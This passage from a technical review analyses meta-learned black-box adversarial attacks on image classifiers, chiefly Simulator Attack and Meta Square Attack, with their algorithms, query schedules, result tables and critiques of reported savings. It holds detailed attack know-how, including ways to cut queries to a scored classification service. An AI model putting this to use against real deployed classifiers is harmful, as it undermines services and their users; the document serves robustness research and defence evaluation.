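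The Simulator itself is a ResNet-34. Its training loss comes from knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's scores. If $p_{i,1}$ and $p_{i,2}$ are the source model's logits for the two probes in pair $i$, and $\hat p_{i,1}$ and $\hat p_{i,2}$ are the Simulator's, then the loss over $n$ pairs is

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\|\hat p_{i,1}-p_{i,1}\|^2 + \|\hat p_{i,2}-p_{i,2}\|^2\Big).$$

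The attacker splits every task in half. The first 50 pairs give the inner loss $J^{\text{train}}$ and the last 50 give the outer loss $J^{\text{test}}$. Starting from $\theta_0 = \theta$, the inner loop takes twelve gradient steps on the first half,

$$\theta_{j+1} = \theta_j - \lambda_1 \nabla J^{\text{train}}(\theta_j), \qquad j = 0, \dots, 11,$$

and the outer loop measures how well the resulting weights predict the second half. It averages the gradient of that loss over a batch of $K = 30$ tasks and updates the starting weights:

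$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta J_k^{\text{test}}(\theta_{k,12}).$$

As in MAML, the derivative has to pass back through the inner steps, here all twelve of them. For one task, that gives

$$\nabla_\theta J^{\text{test}}(\theta_{12}) = \big(I-\lambda_1 H_0\big)\big(I-\lambda_1 H_1\big)\cdots\big(I-\lambda_1 H_{11}\big)\,\nabla J^{\text{test}}(\theta_{12}),$$

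where $H_j$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J^{\text{train}}$ at $\theta_j$. The attacker never needs to write out these matrices, only to multiply a vector by each in turn, but the computer has to keep all twelve steps in memory. Three passes over the tasks give about 3,000 outer updates.

This is much closer to real meta-learning than Du and colleagues' printed algorithm. The outer loss is low only if the starting weights let the Simulator learn from the early part of an attack and predict the later part, which is roughly what it has to do against a real target.

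Training and attack differ in how many pairs the Simulator adapts to and predicts, although Ma and colleagues describe the two as connected "seamlessly". In training, the Simulator adapts to 50 consecutive pairs and then predicts the next 50. During an attack, it adapts to ten pairs and predicts only the next four before being corrected with the target's answers. It therefore predicts less far ahead during an attack, but has a fifth of the data to learn from.

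The loss also treats each probe separately, whereas Bandits uses only the difference between the two probes in a pair. If the Simulator's loss is too high by the same amount on both probes, the errors cancel, but if the errors differ even slightly, they can reverse the step. A loss on the differences would suit the attack better. Ma and colleagues measure the Simulator's accuracy during an attack by the squared error of the logits, which does not show how often the sign of the difference is right.

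### The attack loop

With the default settings, the attack on one image runs as follows:

1. For the first ten iterations, run Bandits on the target. This takes 20 queries. Store the ten pairs of probes and the target's scores in a queue.
2. Fine-tune the Simulator on the queue for ten gradient steps.
3. For the next four iterations, run Bandits on the Simulator.
4. In the fifth iteration, send the pair of probes to the target. Add the answers to the queue, which drops its oldest pair, and fine-tune the Simulator for three to five more steps.
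5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack succeeds or runs out of queries.

Whichever network supplies the scores, the rest of the Bandits iteration is the same.

In each iteration on the Simulator, the attack measures the slope of the loss along a single random direction, just as it does on the target, even though the attacker owns the Simulator and could compute its full gradient with one backward pass. Ma and colleagues keep Bandits for these iterations because they trained the Simulator on Bandits' probes. Using one direction per iteration limits how much the attacker learns from the Simulator, since a random direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with the loss gradient for a CIFAR-10 image.

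In a 100-iteration attack, Simulator Attack queries the target in the first ten iterations and then in every fifth one, for a total of 28 iterations and 56 queries. Bandits alone would use 200. An attack of $N$ iterations uses about $2N/5 + 16$ queries instead of $2N$, so the longest attacks need only a little over a fifth as many.

This count leaves out queries that check whether the image already fools the target. The printed algorithm has no such check. If the attacker sent the updated image to the target after every iteration, 100 iterations would take 156 queries with the Simulator and 300 without it, and the saving would shrink from a factor of 3.6 to 1.9. But the attacker can mostly avoid separate checks. In the ℓ2 attack, the two probes are so close to the current image that the target almost always gives all three the same label, so the attacker can also use the answers to the probes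 to tell whether the attack has succeeded.

Ma and colleagues appear to count only the probes. In the earlier version, every median they report for Bandits and the Simulator Attack is even, as expected if each iteration on the target uses two queries. If they had also counted a check in each Bandits iteration, its query counts would be multiples of three, and most of its medians are not.

The attack also needs more information than Meta Attack, since the Simulator learns from the logits of every class. If a service returns probabilities, the attacker can take their logarithms, which differ from the logits by the same constant for every class. The constant doesn't affect the margin, but it changes the distillation loss, so the attacker would have to remove it, for example by subtracting the mean from both the target's and the Simulator's scores. A service that returns only some of its scores,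 as Google's did, would leave gaps in the fine-tuning data.

### Untargeted attacks on undefended classifiers

Ma and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each dataset, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image and perturbation bounds of 4.6 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. The CIFAR targets were the 272-layer PyramidNet-272, two wide ResNets (WRN-28 and WRN-40), and GDAS, a small network found by automated architecture search. The TinyImageNet targets were DenseNet-121 and two versions of ResNeXt-101.

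Besides the baseline, Bandits, the table includes P-RGF, which estimates the gradient from random directions biased towards a surrogate model's gradient. The surrogate was a single pretrained network with no meta-training, a ResNet-110 for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-101 for TinyImageNet. Each cell gives the attack success rate and the average number of queries.

| Dataset and norm | Target | P-RGF | Bandits | Simulator Attack |
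|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | PyramidNet-272 | 100%, 64 | 100%, 151 | 100%, 92 |
| | GDAS | 100%, 40 | 100%, 66 | 100%, 34 |
| | WRN-28 | 100%, 76 | 100%, 107 | 100%, 48 |
| | WRN-40 | 100%, 73 | 100%, 98 | 100%, 51 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | PyramidNet-272 | 97.3%, 742 | 99.6%, 1,015 | 96.5%, 779 |
| | GDAS | 97.9%, 337 | 100%, 391 | 99.9%, 248 |
| | WRN-28 | 97.7%, 703 | 99.4%, 611 | 98.1%, 466 |
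| | WRN-40 | 98.0%, 564 | 99.9%, 542 | 98.8%, 419 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | PyramidNet-272 | 99.3%, 308 | 100%, 266 | 100%, 129 |
| | GDAS | 98.2%, 220 | 100%, 209 | 100%, 124 |
| | WRN-28 | 98.0%, 371 | 99.8%, 262 | 99.9%, 196 |
| | WRN-40 | 97.8%, 480 | 99.8%, 260 | 99.9%, 209 |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ | DenseNet-121 | 94.5%, 883 | 99.2%, 964 | 99.4%, 811 |
| | ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 83.9%, 1,583 | 94.1%, 1,737 | 96.8%, 1,380 |
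| | ResNeXt-101 (64×4d) | 85.9%, 1,581 | 95.3%, 1,662 | 97.9%, 1,445 |

The Simulator Attack uses fewer queries than Bandits in every row of the table. In the ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-100, which is not in the table, both methods succeed on every image, and the Simulator Attack averages 29 to 34 queries, compared with 54 to 65 for Bandits.

The ℓ2 tests are easy, though. On a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 allows a change of ℓ2 length at most 1.74, so the ℓ2 bound of 4.6 is more than two and a half times as large. Even plain NES, which spends 50 queries on each gradient estimate, has a median of 50 queries against GDAS on CIFAR-100, so one step is enough for at least half of the images it succeeds on. This leaves few queries for a better attack to save.

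On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ bound, the Simulator Attack uses fewer queries than Bandits but fails more often. Against PyramidNet-272, it fails on 3.5% of images, compared with 0.4% for Bandits. The query averages must cover only successful attacks, because Meta Attack averaged 4,101 queries against one of the ResNeXt targets despite failing on two thirds of the images, which would be impossible if each failure counted as 10,000. If each failure is counted as the full 10,000 queries, the saving against PyramidNet-272 disappears, with the Simulator Attack averaging about 1,100 queries per image and Bandits about 1,050. Against WRN-28 and WRN-40, the Simulator Attack still saves about 3%. Its advantage remains clear only against GDAS, where it averages about 260 queries and Bandits 391.

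On TinyImageNet, by contrast, the Simulator Attack succeeds more often than Bandits and uses fewer queries. For the 32×4d version of ResNeXt-101, including failed attacks in the query count widens the gap, to about 1,660 queries for the Simulator Attack and 2,220 for Bandits.

P-RGF has an advantage over the Simulator Attack on PyramidNet-272 for CIFAR-10. In ℓ∞ it succeeds more often and uses fewer queries. In ℓ2 it averages 64 queries against 92, although its median is higher (62 against 52). It does clearly worse on CIFAR-100 and fails much more often on TinyImageNet. Still, for at least one target, an attacker with one ordinary pretrained network can match or beat a Simulator trained on 14 networks.

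### How much a simulated iteration is worth

The schedule should reduce queries to the target by a factor of 3.6 over 100 iterations, and by more in longer attacks. The measured reductions are mostly between 1.2 and 2.2 times, so the Simulator Attack must need more iterations than Bandits. The number of iterations can be calculated from the median query count. Half of that count is the number of iterations that queried the target, and the schedule then gives the number that queried the Simulator.

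| Untargeted attack, median image | Bandits, on the target | Simulator Attack, on the target | Simulator Attack, on the Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-272, ℓ2 | 21 | 12 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28, ℓ2 | 40 | 17 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet-272, ℓ2 | 55 | 26 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28, ℓ∞ | 112 | 93 | 332 |
| TinyImageNet, DenseNet-121, ℓ∞ | 260 | about 215 | about 820 |

In the first row, eight iterations on the Simulator replace nine on the target, so a simulated iteration is as useful as a real one. Ten of the 12 iterations on the target are the warm-up, so any attack that lasts longer than the warm-up needs at least those ten. In the ℓ2 attack on WRN-28, 28 simulated iterations replace 23 real ones. But in the ℓ∞ attack on the same network, 332 simulated iterations replace only 19 real ones, and on TinyImageNet about 820 replace about 45. These figures assume that the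 reported counts follow the printed schedule, and the two attacks do not succeed on exactly the same images, but neither caveat is likely to explain a gap this large.

The pattern fits a Simulator that is accurate near the start of an attack and much less useful once the easy progress is over. In the ℓ∞ attack, each step moves a pixel value by 1/255, so values reach the edge of the permitted region after eight steps in the same direction. From then on, the image changes only where the estimated gradient changes sign, and small errors in the Simulator's output could easily determine where that happens. This explanation is a guess that the published experiments do not test.

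A simulated step also goes unchecked. If the Simulator is wrong, Bandits takes four steps on its answers before the target has any say, and the errors remain in the running estimate of the gradient. A second attack with the same first author, SWITCH, takes the opposite approach. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, compute the exact gradient of a fixed pretrained surrogate and check every step on the target:

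- The attack moves the image along the surrogate's gradient and spends one query to measure the target's loss there. If the loss has not fallen, it keeps the step.
- If the loss has fallen, it spends a second query on a step in the opposite direction. When the loss is close to linear near the image, it has to rise one way if it falls the other.
- If both steps lower the loss, SWITCH takes the less harmful one. A variant, SWITCH-RGF, instead spends extra queries (50, for example) on estimating the gradient from random directions.

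SWITCH therefore uses one or two queries in every iteration, while the Simulator Attack uses two in every fifth iteration. But SWITCH uses the surrogate's whole gradient at each step and needs no meta-training.

### Targeted attacks and the prediction interval

After the warm-up, the attack queries the target once every $m$ iterations, where $m$ is the prediction interval and defaults to 5. Raising $m$ saves queries per iteration, but the Simulator is corrected less often. Ma and colleagues tried values of $m$ up to 90 in an ℓ2 attack on WRN-28. In the targeted attack, the success rate fell as $m$ grew, which they attributed to the Simulator imitating the target less accurately on a harder problem.

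They therefore ran the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with $m = 3$ as well as $m = 5$. With $m = 3$, 100 iterations take 80 queries, compared with 56 for $m = 5$. As in Du and colleagues' tests, the chosen class is the one after the correct class in the dataset's numbering. The table shows two of the four targets.

| Dataset and norm | Target | Bandits | Simulator Attack, $m=3$ | Simulator Attack, $m=5$ |
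|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | PyramidNet-272 | 99.7%, 852 | 99.1%, 896 | 97.6%, 815 |
| | WRN-40 | 98.4%, 997 | 95.6%, 980 | 94.0%, 793 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | PyramidNet-272 | 84.5%, 2,830 | 80.9%, 2,655 | 78.7%, 2,474 |
| | WRN-40 | 79.8%, 2,128 | 82.2%, 1,806 | 80.3%, 1,660 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | PyramidNet-272 | 99.6%, 1,442 | 99.3%, 921 | 97.8%, 829 |
| | WRN-40 | 91.5%, 2,436 | 92.6%, 1,552 | 83.9%, 1,211 |
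| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | PyramidNet-272 | 81.2%, 3,222 | 89.4%, 2,732 | 83.7%, 2,410 |
| | WRN-40 | 56.0%, 3,465 | 64.3%, 3,238 | 60.0%, 2,823 |

Going from $m = 3$ to $m = 5$ lowers both the average number of queries and the success rate in every row. The tradeoff is worst for the ℓ2 attack on WRN-40 with CIFAR-100, where the attacker uses 341 fewer queries per success but its success rate drops by almost nine percentage points. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, $m = 3$ does better, with an average of about 2,180 queries per image, compared with 2,630 for $m = 5$ and 3,080 for Bandits.

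On CIFAR-10, the Simulator helps little in the ℓ2 attack. At $m = 3$, the attack on PyramidNet-272 uses more queries than Bandits and succeeds slightly less often. The Simulator does better on CIFAR-100, where at $m = 3$ the attack's success rate is eight points higher than that of Bandits on both ℓ∞ targets in the table, with fewer queries. One possible reason is that each query returns 100 scores instead of ten, which gives the Simulator more to learn from. The source models and tasks also differ, so the effect of the extra scores is hard to isolate.

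For all four targets, the final version of the paper lists the same CIFAR-10 ℓ2 results under an interval of $m = 5$ that the earlier version lists under $m = 3$. One set of labels must be wrong, but the trend is the same in both versions.

The TinyImageNet results are the strongest for targeted attacks. Under the ℓ2 bound, the Simulator Attack reached 84.9% success on the 32×4d ResNeXt with 2,558 queries on average, while Bandits reached 72.2% with 3,550. NES succeeded more often than either on both ResNeXt targets, at about 88%, but used nearly twice as many queries as the Simulator Attack. Unlike the other two, NES starts a targeted attack with an image that already belongs to the chosen class and gradually brings it closer to the original, which may help it on hard images.

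Two other settings mattered less. A longer warm-up only adds queries. Changing the queue length made no clear difference to the number of queries, so the attack does not seem to depend on how far back its fine-tuning data go.

### Claimed and measured savings

In the abstract and conclusion of the final paper, Ma and colleagues claim that the Simulator Attack reduces queries by "several orders of magnitude" compared with the baseline, which they name as Bandits. But in the results section they report a saving over Bandits of up to a factor of two, and the abstract of the earlier version also puts it at about two.

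The tables support the smaller claim. Over the 16 untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Bandits uses on average 1.7 times as many queries as the Simulator Attack, and at most 2.2 times as many. On TinyImageNet the ratio is about 1.2 for untargeted attacks and 1.4 for targeted ones. A saving of several orders of magnitude would be impossible in the ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-100, because Bandits needs only about 60 queries per image there, and a hundredth of that is less than one query.

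Only the comparison with Meta Attack comes close to the claim. In the untargeted ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-10, Meta Attack averaged between 1,611 and 2,359 queries, 26 to 47 times as many as the Simulator Attack. On TinyImageNet in ℓ∞, it used only three to five times as many, though it also failed on 29% to 66% of the images.

Ma and colleagues attribute Meta Attack's poor results to its query-heavy finite differences and to a small autoencoder that predicts large gradients poorly. But its results also depend heavily on their setup. They measured 125 positions per round, a quarter of the number Du and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and added their own code to make the attack work under an ℓ∞ bound. Meta Attack's ℓ∞ success rate against PyramidNet-272 on CIFAR-10 was 33.8% in the earlier version of their paper and 90.6% in the final version, with the same bound and query limit. Because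 the baseline changed by 57 points between versions, it is weak support for a claim about orders of magnitude.

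## Meta Square Attack: a learned controller for random search

Meta Square Attack, which Yatsura and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2021, uses two very small networks to choose the size and colour of each square. The rest of Square Attack stays the same. Every query goes to the target, whereas Meta Attack and the Simulator Attack both train a network to replace some of the queries.

### The hand-tuned schedule

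Square Attack's schedule for shrinking its squares has one tunable number, the share of the image that the first square covers. The share then halves after 0.1, 0.5, 2, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the query budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest a starting share of 5% for ImageNet, 1% for targeted attacks on ImageNet, and 30% for CIFAR-10.

The halving points are percentages of the query budget, so the attacker has to fix the budget before starting, and the size of the square at a given query depends on that budget. On CIFAR-10, the 250th square is two pixels wide with a budget of 500 queries and six pixels wide with a budget of 5,000. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's suite of attacks for testing defences, includes Square Attack with a different schedule. The first square covers 80% of the image, and the halving points are always those of a 10,000-query attack, so the 250th square is ten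 pixels wide whatever the budget.

The better schedule depends on the number of queries. On the 16 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers in Yatsura and colleagues' main test, AutoAttack's schedule did better on every classifier with 500 queries, and the original did better on every classifier with 5,000. An attack only gives an upper limit on how robust a classifier is, so a badly tuned attack makes a defence look better than it is. *Towards Efficient Black-Box Robustness Evaluation and Certifying Robustness against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Yatsura, 2024) cites a finding by Lord and colleagues that the efficiency of another attack, P-RGF, also depends heavily on its settings.

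### The meta-objective and its greedy gradient

Write $\xi^t$ for the perturbation after $t$ steps and $\delta^{t+1}$ for the next proposed change. The attack draws the change from a distribution $\mathcal{D}_\omega$, where $\omega$ stands for the weights of the two networks. Random search then keeps whichever perturbation gives the higher loss:

$$\xi^{t+1} = \underset{\xi\,\in\,\{\xi^t,\;\Pi_\varepsilon(\xi^t+\delta^{t+1})\}}{\arg\max}\; L(f,x,y,\xi), \qquad \delta^{t+1}\sim\mathcal{D}_\omega.$$

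$L(f,x,y,\xi)$ is the loss of classifier $f$ on image $x$ with correct class $y$ and perturbation $\xi$. If $\xi^\omega$ is the perturbation at the end of the attack, the best weights are

$$\omega^* = \arg\max_\omega\; \mathbb{E}_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi^\omega}\; L(f,x,y,\xi^\omega).$$

The three expectations are over classifiers, labelled images, and the attack's random choices. Training replaces the first two with sums over the source models and a set of images.

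The obvious way to maximise this is to differentiate the final loss with respect to $\omega$. But the final perturbation depends on a chain of hundreds or thousands of random proposals, each followed by a yes-or-no decision. A gradient through the whole chain would be extremely noisy, and it would tend to vanish or explode along the way. Yatsura and colleagues therefore treat the current perturbation as a constant at every step and differentiate only the next proposal:

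$$g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{f}\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\nabla_\omega L\big(f,x,y,\Pi_\varepsilon(\xi^t+\delta^{t+1})\big), \qquad \nabla_\omega\,\xi^t := 0,$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. By the chain rule, each term is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which takes one backward pass through the source model, multiplied by the effect of the weights on the proposed square.

For the loss in this formula, they use the gain in cross-entropy, a standard measure of how little probability the classifier gives to the correct class:

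$$\big(h(\xi^t+\delta^{t+1}) - h(\xi^t)\big)_+,$$

where $h$ is the cross-entropy and the subscript replaces negative values with zero. A rejected square therefore has no influence on the gradient. Random search accepts exactly the squares with a positive gain, so the sum of the gains is the total rise in the loss over the attack. The training loss thus measures the whole attack, and only its gradient is short-sighted.

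The greedy gradient credits a square only with the loss it adds immediately, not with later gains it makes possible. It undervalues a large square that adds little loss but sets up a coarse pattern useful to the next hundred proposals, and it gives no credit for trying a colour just to find out whether it works. A greedy choice also does not depend on the number of queries left, because the square with the largest expected gain at this step is the same with 50 queries left as with 5,000. The attacker therefore does not have to fix the budget in advance, but the networks cannot plan for a long attack. Yatsura and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation makes training myopic and report that it works reasonably well in practice, though they do not compare it with a less greedy one.

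### Two networks with two inputs each

Both controllers are fully connected networks with two inputs, two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and one output. Each controller has 151 weights, compared with about 21 million in the Simulator. Yatsura and colleagues did not tune the controllers' design.

The size controller's first input is the number of queries so far, encoded as $\log_2(t/T+1)$ with $T$ set to 5,000, so that it stays between 0 and 1. The second is a running record of recent success,

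$$R^t = \gamma R^{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{r^t}{0.25}, \qquad R^0 = 1.$$

Here $r^t$ is 1 if the latest square raised the loss and 0 if it did not, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly old results lose influence. A running value of 1 means that about one in four recent proposals succeeded. The network's output passes through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the attack scales the result to a square width between one pixel and the largest allowed.

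The networks receive no other information, such as the image, the scores or the positions of earlier squares, and they use only one bit from each query. Meta Attack and the Simulator fine-tune their networks during an attack, but Meta Square Attack does not. Each of its networks applies the same function of two numbers to every target, and its output depends on the target only through the success record, so it is closer to a well-chosen rule than to a model of the target.

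The colour controller chooses among eight colours, one for each way of shifting the red, green and blue channels by +ε or −ε. "White" raises all three channels and "black" lowers all three. The attack runs the same network once per colour, giving it the query count and that colour's recent success record, and the network returns a number $\alpha_i$. A softmax turns the eight numbers into probabilities, and a small minimum probability ensures that every colour can still be sampled. This minimum partly makes up for the lack of credit for exploration in training.

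Because the eight runs share their weights and none of the inputs identifies the colour, the network cannot store a fixed preference for a colour such as blue. Any preference has to come from the record of the current attack.

Yatsura and colleagues left the third choice, the square's position, uniformly random, as in Square Attack.

### Getting gradients through discrete choices

Each square's side length is a whole number of pixels, and its colour is one of eight. A tiny change in a network's weights usually changes neither, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore requires a smooth approximation of both choices.

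Yatsura and colleagues allow squares of fractional width during training. Let $s$ be the width the controller outputs and $o$ the largest odd number that does not exceed it. The attack fills a square of width $o$ and blends the new colour with the old in a one-pixel border around it. The new colour has a weight of $k = (s-o)/2$ along the sides and $k^2$ at the corners. For a width of 4, the core is three pixels wide, the side pixels get half the new colour and the corners a quarter. The weights add up to $9 + 12\times 0.5 + 4\times 0.25 = 16$ pixels, the area of a 4 × 4 square, and the total is $s^2$ for every $s$. Because the border changes smoothly with $s$, the gradient indicates whether a slightly larger square would have raised the loss more. In a real attack, the width is rounded down.

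For the colour, they use the Gumbel-softmax, a standard method for differentiating through a random choice. The attack adds independent random noise $G_i$ from the Gumbel distribution to each $\alpha_i$ and picks the colour with the largest total, which selects each colour with exactly its softmax probability. The randomness now sits in the noise, which does not depend on the weights, but picking the largest total is still a jump. So the forward pass uses the colour picked, while the backward pass pretends that the square had a blend of all eight colours with weights

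$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big((\alpha_i+G_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\alpha_j+G_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature that sets how sharply the blend favours the largest total.

### Meta-training on a single classifier

The meta-objective averages over many classifiers, but Yatsura and colleagues trained on only one, a ResNet18 that they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 themselves. They chose it because an attacker could reproduce it easily and with little compute. Ma and colleagues used 14 source models for CIFAR-10, and Du and colleagues used three. Yatsura and colleagues say that more source models might improve generalisation, but that a controller trained on one already generalised well enough.

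Meta Attack and the Simulator have to learn how classifiers respond to particular images, so their networks can easily fit one source model's quirks. Meta Square Attack's controllers take only the query count and the success rate as input, which leaves little room for fitting such quirks. The source model's training regime could still matter, because it affects how hard the model is to attack and therefore the success rates that the controllers encounter during training.

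Training used 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 test set, none of which appeared in the evaluation. It made ten passes over these images, running the attack for 1,000 queries on each image per pass, for a total of ten million queries to the attacker's own model. The loss was close to its minimum after two passes, and one graphics card was enough. Every attack ran for all 1,000 queries, even if it had already changed the prediction, because dropping an image would make the training loss jump. Part of the training signal therefore comes from raising the loss on images that already fool the model, which does not improve the success rate. Yatsura and colleagues still found that the loss tracked robust accuracy reasonably well.

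### Results on 16 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers

The targets come from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers built to resist attack. Most are wide ResNets, much larger than the source model. Each result averages at least three runs on 1,000 images with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. Yatsura and colleagues report robust accuracy at four query budgets instead of an average number of queries, because Square Attack's schedule changes with the budget.

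The table shows how many percentage points further Meta Square Attack lowers robust accuracy than the better of the two hand-made schedules. The last column shows the gain from the size controller alone, with colours still chosen uniformly at random. Its values are averages calculated for this report from the results for each model.

| Query budget | Mean gain, both controllers | Smallest and largest gain | Mean gain, size controller alone |
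|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 | 3.1 to 5.6 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 2.7 to 5.4 | 3.2 |
| 2,500 | 1.63 | 0.9 to 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 | −0.1 to 1.0 | −0.1 |

(At 1,000 queries, the individual results for both controllers average 3.74 rather than 3.87. At the other budgets they match the summary.)

The gains at small budgets are large compared with the differences between runs, which are mostly 0.2 points or less. At these budgets, Meta Square Attack needs about half as many queries as the better hand-made schedule. With 500 queries, it leaves robust accuracy only 0.2 points higher on average than that schedule does with 1,000. At 5,000 queries, it still gives lower robust accuracy on 14 of the 16 models, but by less than half a point on average.

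Some of the decline is unavoidable, because a longer attack leaves fewer images that could still be fooled. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy for each model, measured with stronger attacks, including white-box ones. Averaged over the 16 models, the better hand-made schedule leaves robust accuracy about 21 points above that figure at 500 queries and about six points above it at 5,000. But that gap shrinks by a factor of a little over three, while Meta Square Attack's gain shrinks by a factor of eleven.

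Another cause is that the controllers trained only on attacks of 1,000 queries, so they have to extrapolate beyond that point. The input that encodes elapsed queries ran from 0 to 0.26 during training, but goes up to 1 in a 5,000-query attack. Consistent with this, the size controller used alone does slightly worse at 5,000 queries than Square Attack's original schedule on 13 of the 16 models. If the attacks were simply running out of images they could still fool, the two schedules should perform equally well. The greedy gradient may also contribute, since planning ahead matters more in a long attack.

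The ℓ2 results, however, suggest that the quality of the hand-made schedule matters at least as much. Yatsura and colleagues trained a second size controller on ℓ2 attacks and tested it, with the colour controller from the ℓ∞ attack, on five classifiers under an ℓ2 bound of 0.5. They report an improvement of about 3 points over Square Attack's original schedule at every budget. AutoAttack's schedule beat the original at every budget, and the controllers' average gain over it is about 0.6 points at 500 queries, 0.5 at 1,000, 1.6 at 2,500 and 1.7 at 5,000. In this case the advantage grows with the budget, although the longer attacks are again an extrapolation. Yatsura and colleagues likewise attribute the size of the improvement both to how well the controllers generalise and to how well the hand-made schedule suits the problem.

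### What the controllers learned

Yatsura and colleagues tested the size controller on artificial success records in which every proposal had the same probability of success. The squares shrank over time, as they do in the hand-made schedules, but more slowly when that probability was high. It makes sense to keep making coarse changes while they still raise the loss, and only then move to finer ones. A fixed schedule cannot adapt in this way because it does not depend on the results of earlier queries.

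In a harder test, they set the probability of success to 0.4 for squares up to a hidden target size and 0.1 for larger squares. The target size either stayed constant or changed linearly, unlike in a real attack. The controller received only the successes and failures, but its square sizes followed the hidden target reasonably well.

In attacks on one of the robust classifiers, the colour controller picked black and white about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% per colour under a uniform choice. It picked blue and yellow at about the uniform rate, and each of the other four slightly less than 10% of the time on average. This may be because brightness varies more than hue in photographs, so classifiers rely on it more, but Yatsura and colleagues do not test this. The preference comes from the success records, so other classifiers may produce a different one.

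They also tested each controller separately on one of the 16 classifiers, a robust wide ResNet from Gowal and colleagues. The table shows robust accuracy at each query budget.

| Square sizes | Colours | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | Uniform | 80.6 | 76.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Original schedule | Learned | 81.0 | 76.4 | 69.9 | 67.2 |
| AutoAttack's schedule | Uniform | 80.0 | 76.8 | 72.2 | 69.2 |
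| AutoAttack's schedule | Learned | 79.9 | 76.7 | 71.6 | 68.8 |
| Learned | Uniform | 76.9 | 73.7 | 69.8 | 67.6 |
| Learned | Learned | 76.9 | 73.4 | 69.0 | 67.2 |

The size controller accounts for the whole gain at 500 queries and nearly all of it at 1,000. At 5,000, the original schedule with learned colours does as well as the full attack, so learning the size adds nothing on this model. The colour controller helps with every schedule except at the smallest budget, where it makes the original schedule slightly worse. It starts slowly because it begins each attack with no record of successes. In 500 queries, a uniform choice tries each colour only about 60 times, which is too few for a reliable record.

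The gain splits the same way on the other models. Averaged over all 16, the colour controller adds about 0.2 points at 500 queries and between 0.5 and 0.6 at the larger budgets, and it accounts for the entire gain at 5,000 queries.

### Later changes to the proposals

Yatsura and colleagues proposed applying the same training to other random-search attacks. They also proposed learning where to place the squares, or replacing the squares with other shapes. Later attacks have addressed position and shape, but mostly without advance training.

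*BadPart* (2024) changes how to choose the position of each square. It attacks models that output a number for every pixel. It places a visible patch in the image and improves the patch square by square. At first it picks positions uniformly. Later, it smooths a map of the model's errors with a filter as wide as the current square, then applies a softmax to the values inside the patch to get the probability of choosing each position. The size of the squares still follows a fixed schedule like Square Attack's. Meta Square Attack and *BadPart* thus automate different choices, and an attacker could in principle combine them.

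*Superpixel Attack* (2025) replaces squares with areas that follow the content of the image. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) keeps the squares but describes a perturbation by the side lengths and positions of a fixed number of them. A general-purpose optimiser searches over these values for each image. This removes the need for a hand-written schedule, but nothing carries over from one image to the next.

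Choosing proposals is even harder for attacks that change only a few pixels, by any amount, because they must pick the pixels as well as the values. One such attack, BruSLe, described in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), uses a Bayesian method and a learnable mask to find the pixels worth changing. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) treats all such attacks as a local search with a proposal distribution and an acceptance rule, much as Yatsura and colleagues treat Square Attack. Its own attack still uses the loss to decide which changes to keep, but draws its proposals from the target's gradient. It adds pixels more cautiously than it drops them, because the gradient predicts the benefit of a new pixel less reliably than it measures the contribution of an existing one. The attack needs the target's weights throughout, whereas Meta Square Attack needs gradients only from the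 source model and only during training.

Reinforcement learning can avoid the greedy gradient. It needs no smooth substitute for a discrete choice, and it can credit a choice with gains that come many steps later. *Adversarial Agents* (2025) trains an attacker this way with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm.

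## Recurrent optimisers and reinforcement-learning agents that learn to search

Meta Square Attack learns two settings of a hand-designed search. An attacker can also learn the update rule itself, which turns the target's outputs so far into the next change to the image. The rule can be a recurrent network, trained by backpropagating through whole attacks on a model with known gradients. It can also be learned through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries changes and receives a reward whenever one brings the image closer to a wrong prediction. This method needs no gradients from the target.

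### A recurrent network as the update rule

Ruan, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Learn by Zeroth-Order Oracle*, trained a recurrent attacker called ZO-LSTM. An LSTM is a network that carries a hidden state from one step to the next, so its output can depend on everything it has received during the attack. ZO-LSTM minimises

$$f(x) = \ell(x) + c\,\|x-x_0\|_1,$$

where $\ell$ is the same log-probability margin that Meta Attack uses, and $x_0$ is the original image. The penalty on the size of the change takes the place of a fixed perturbation bound. Once the prediction has flipped, the attack can only lower the loss further by making the change smaller.

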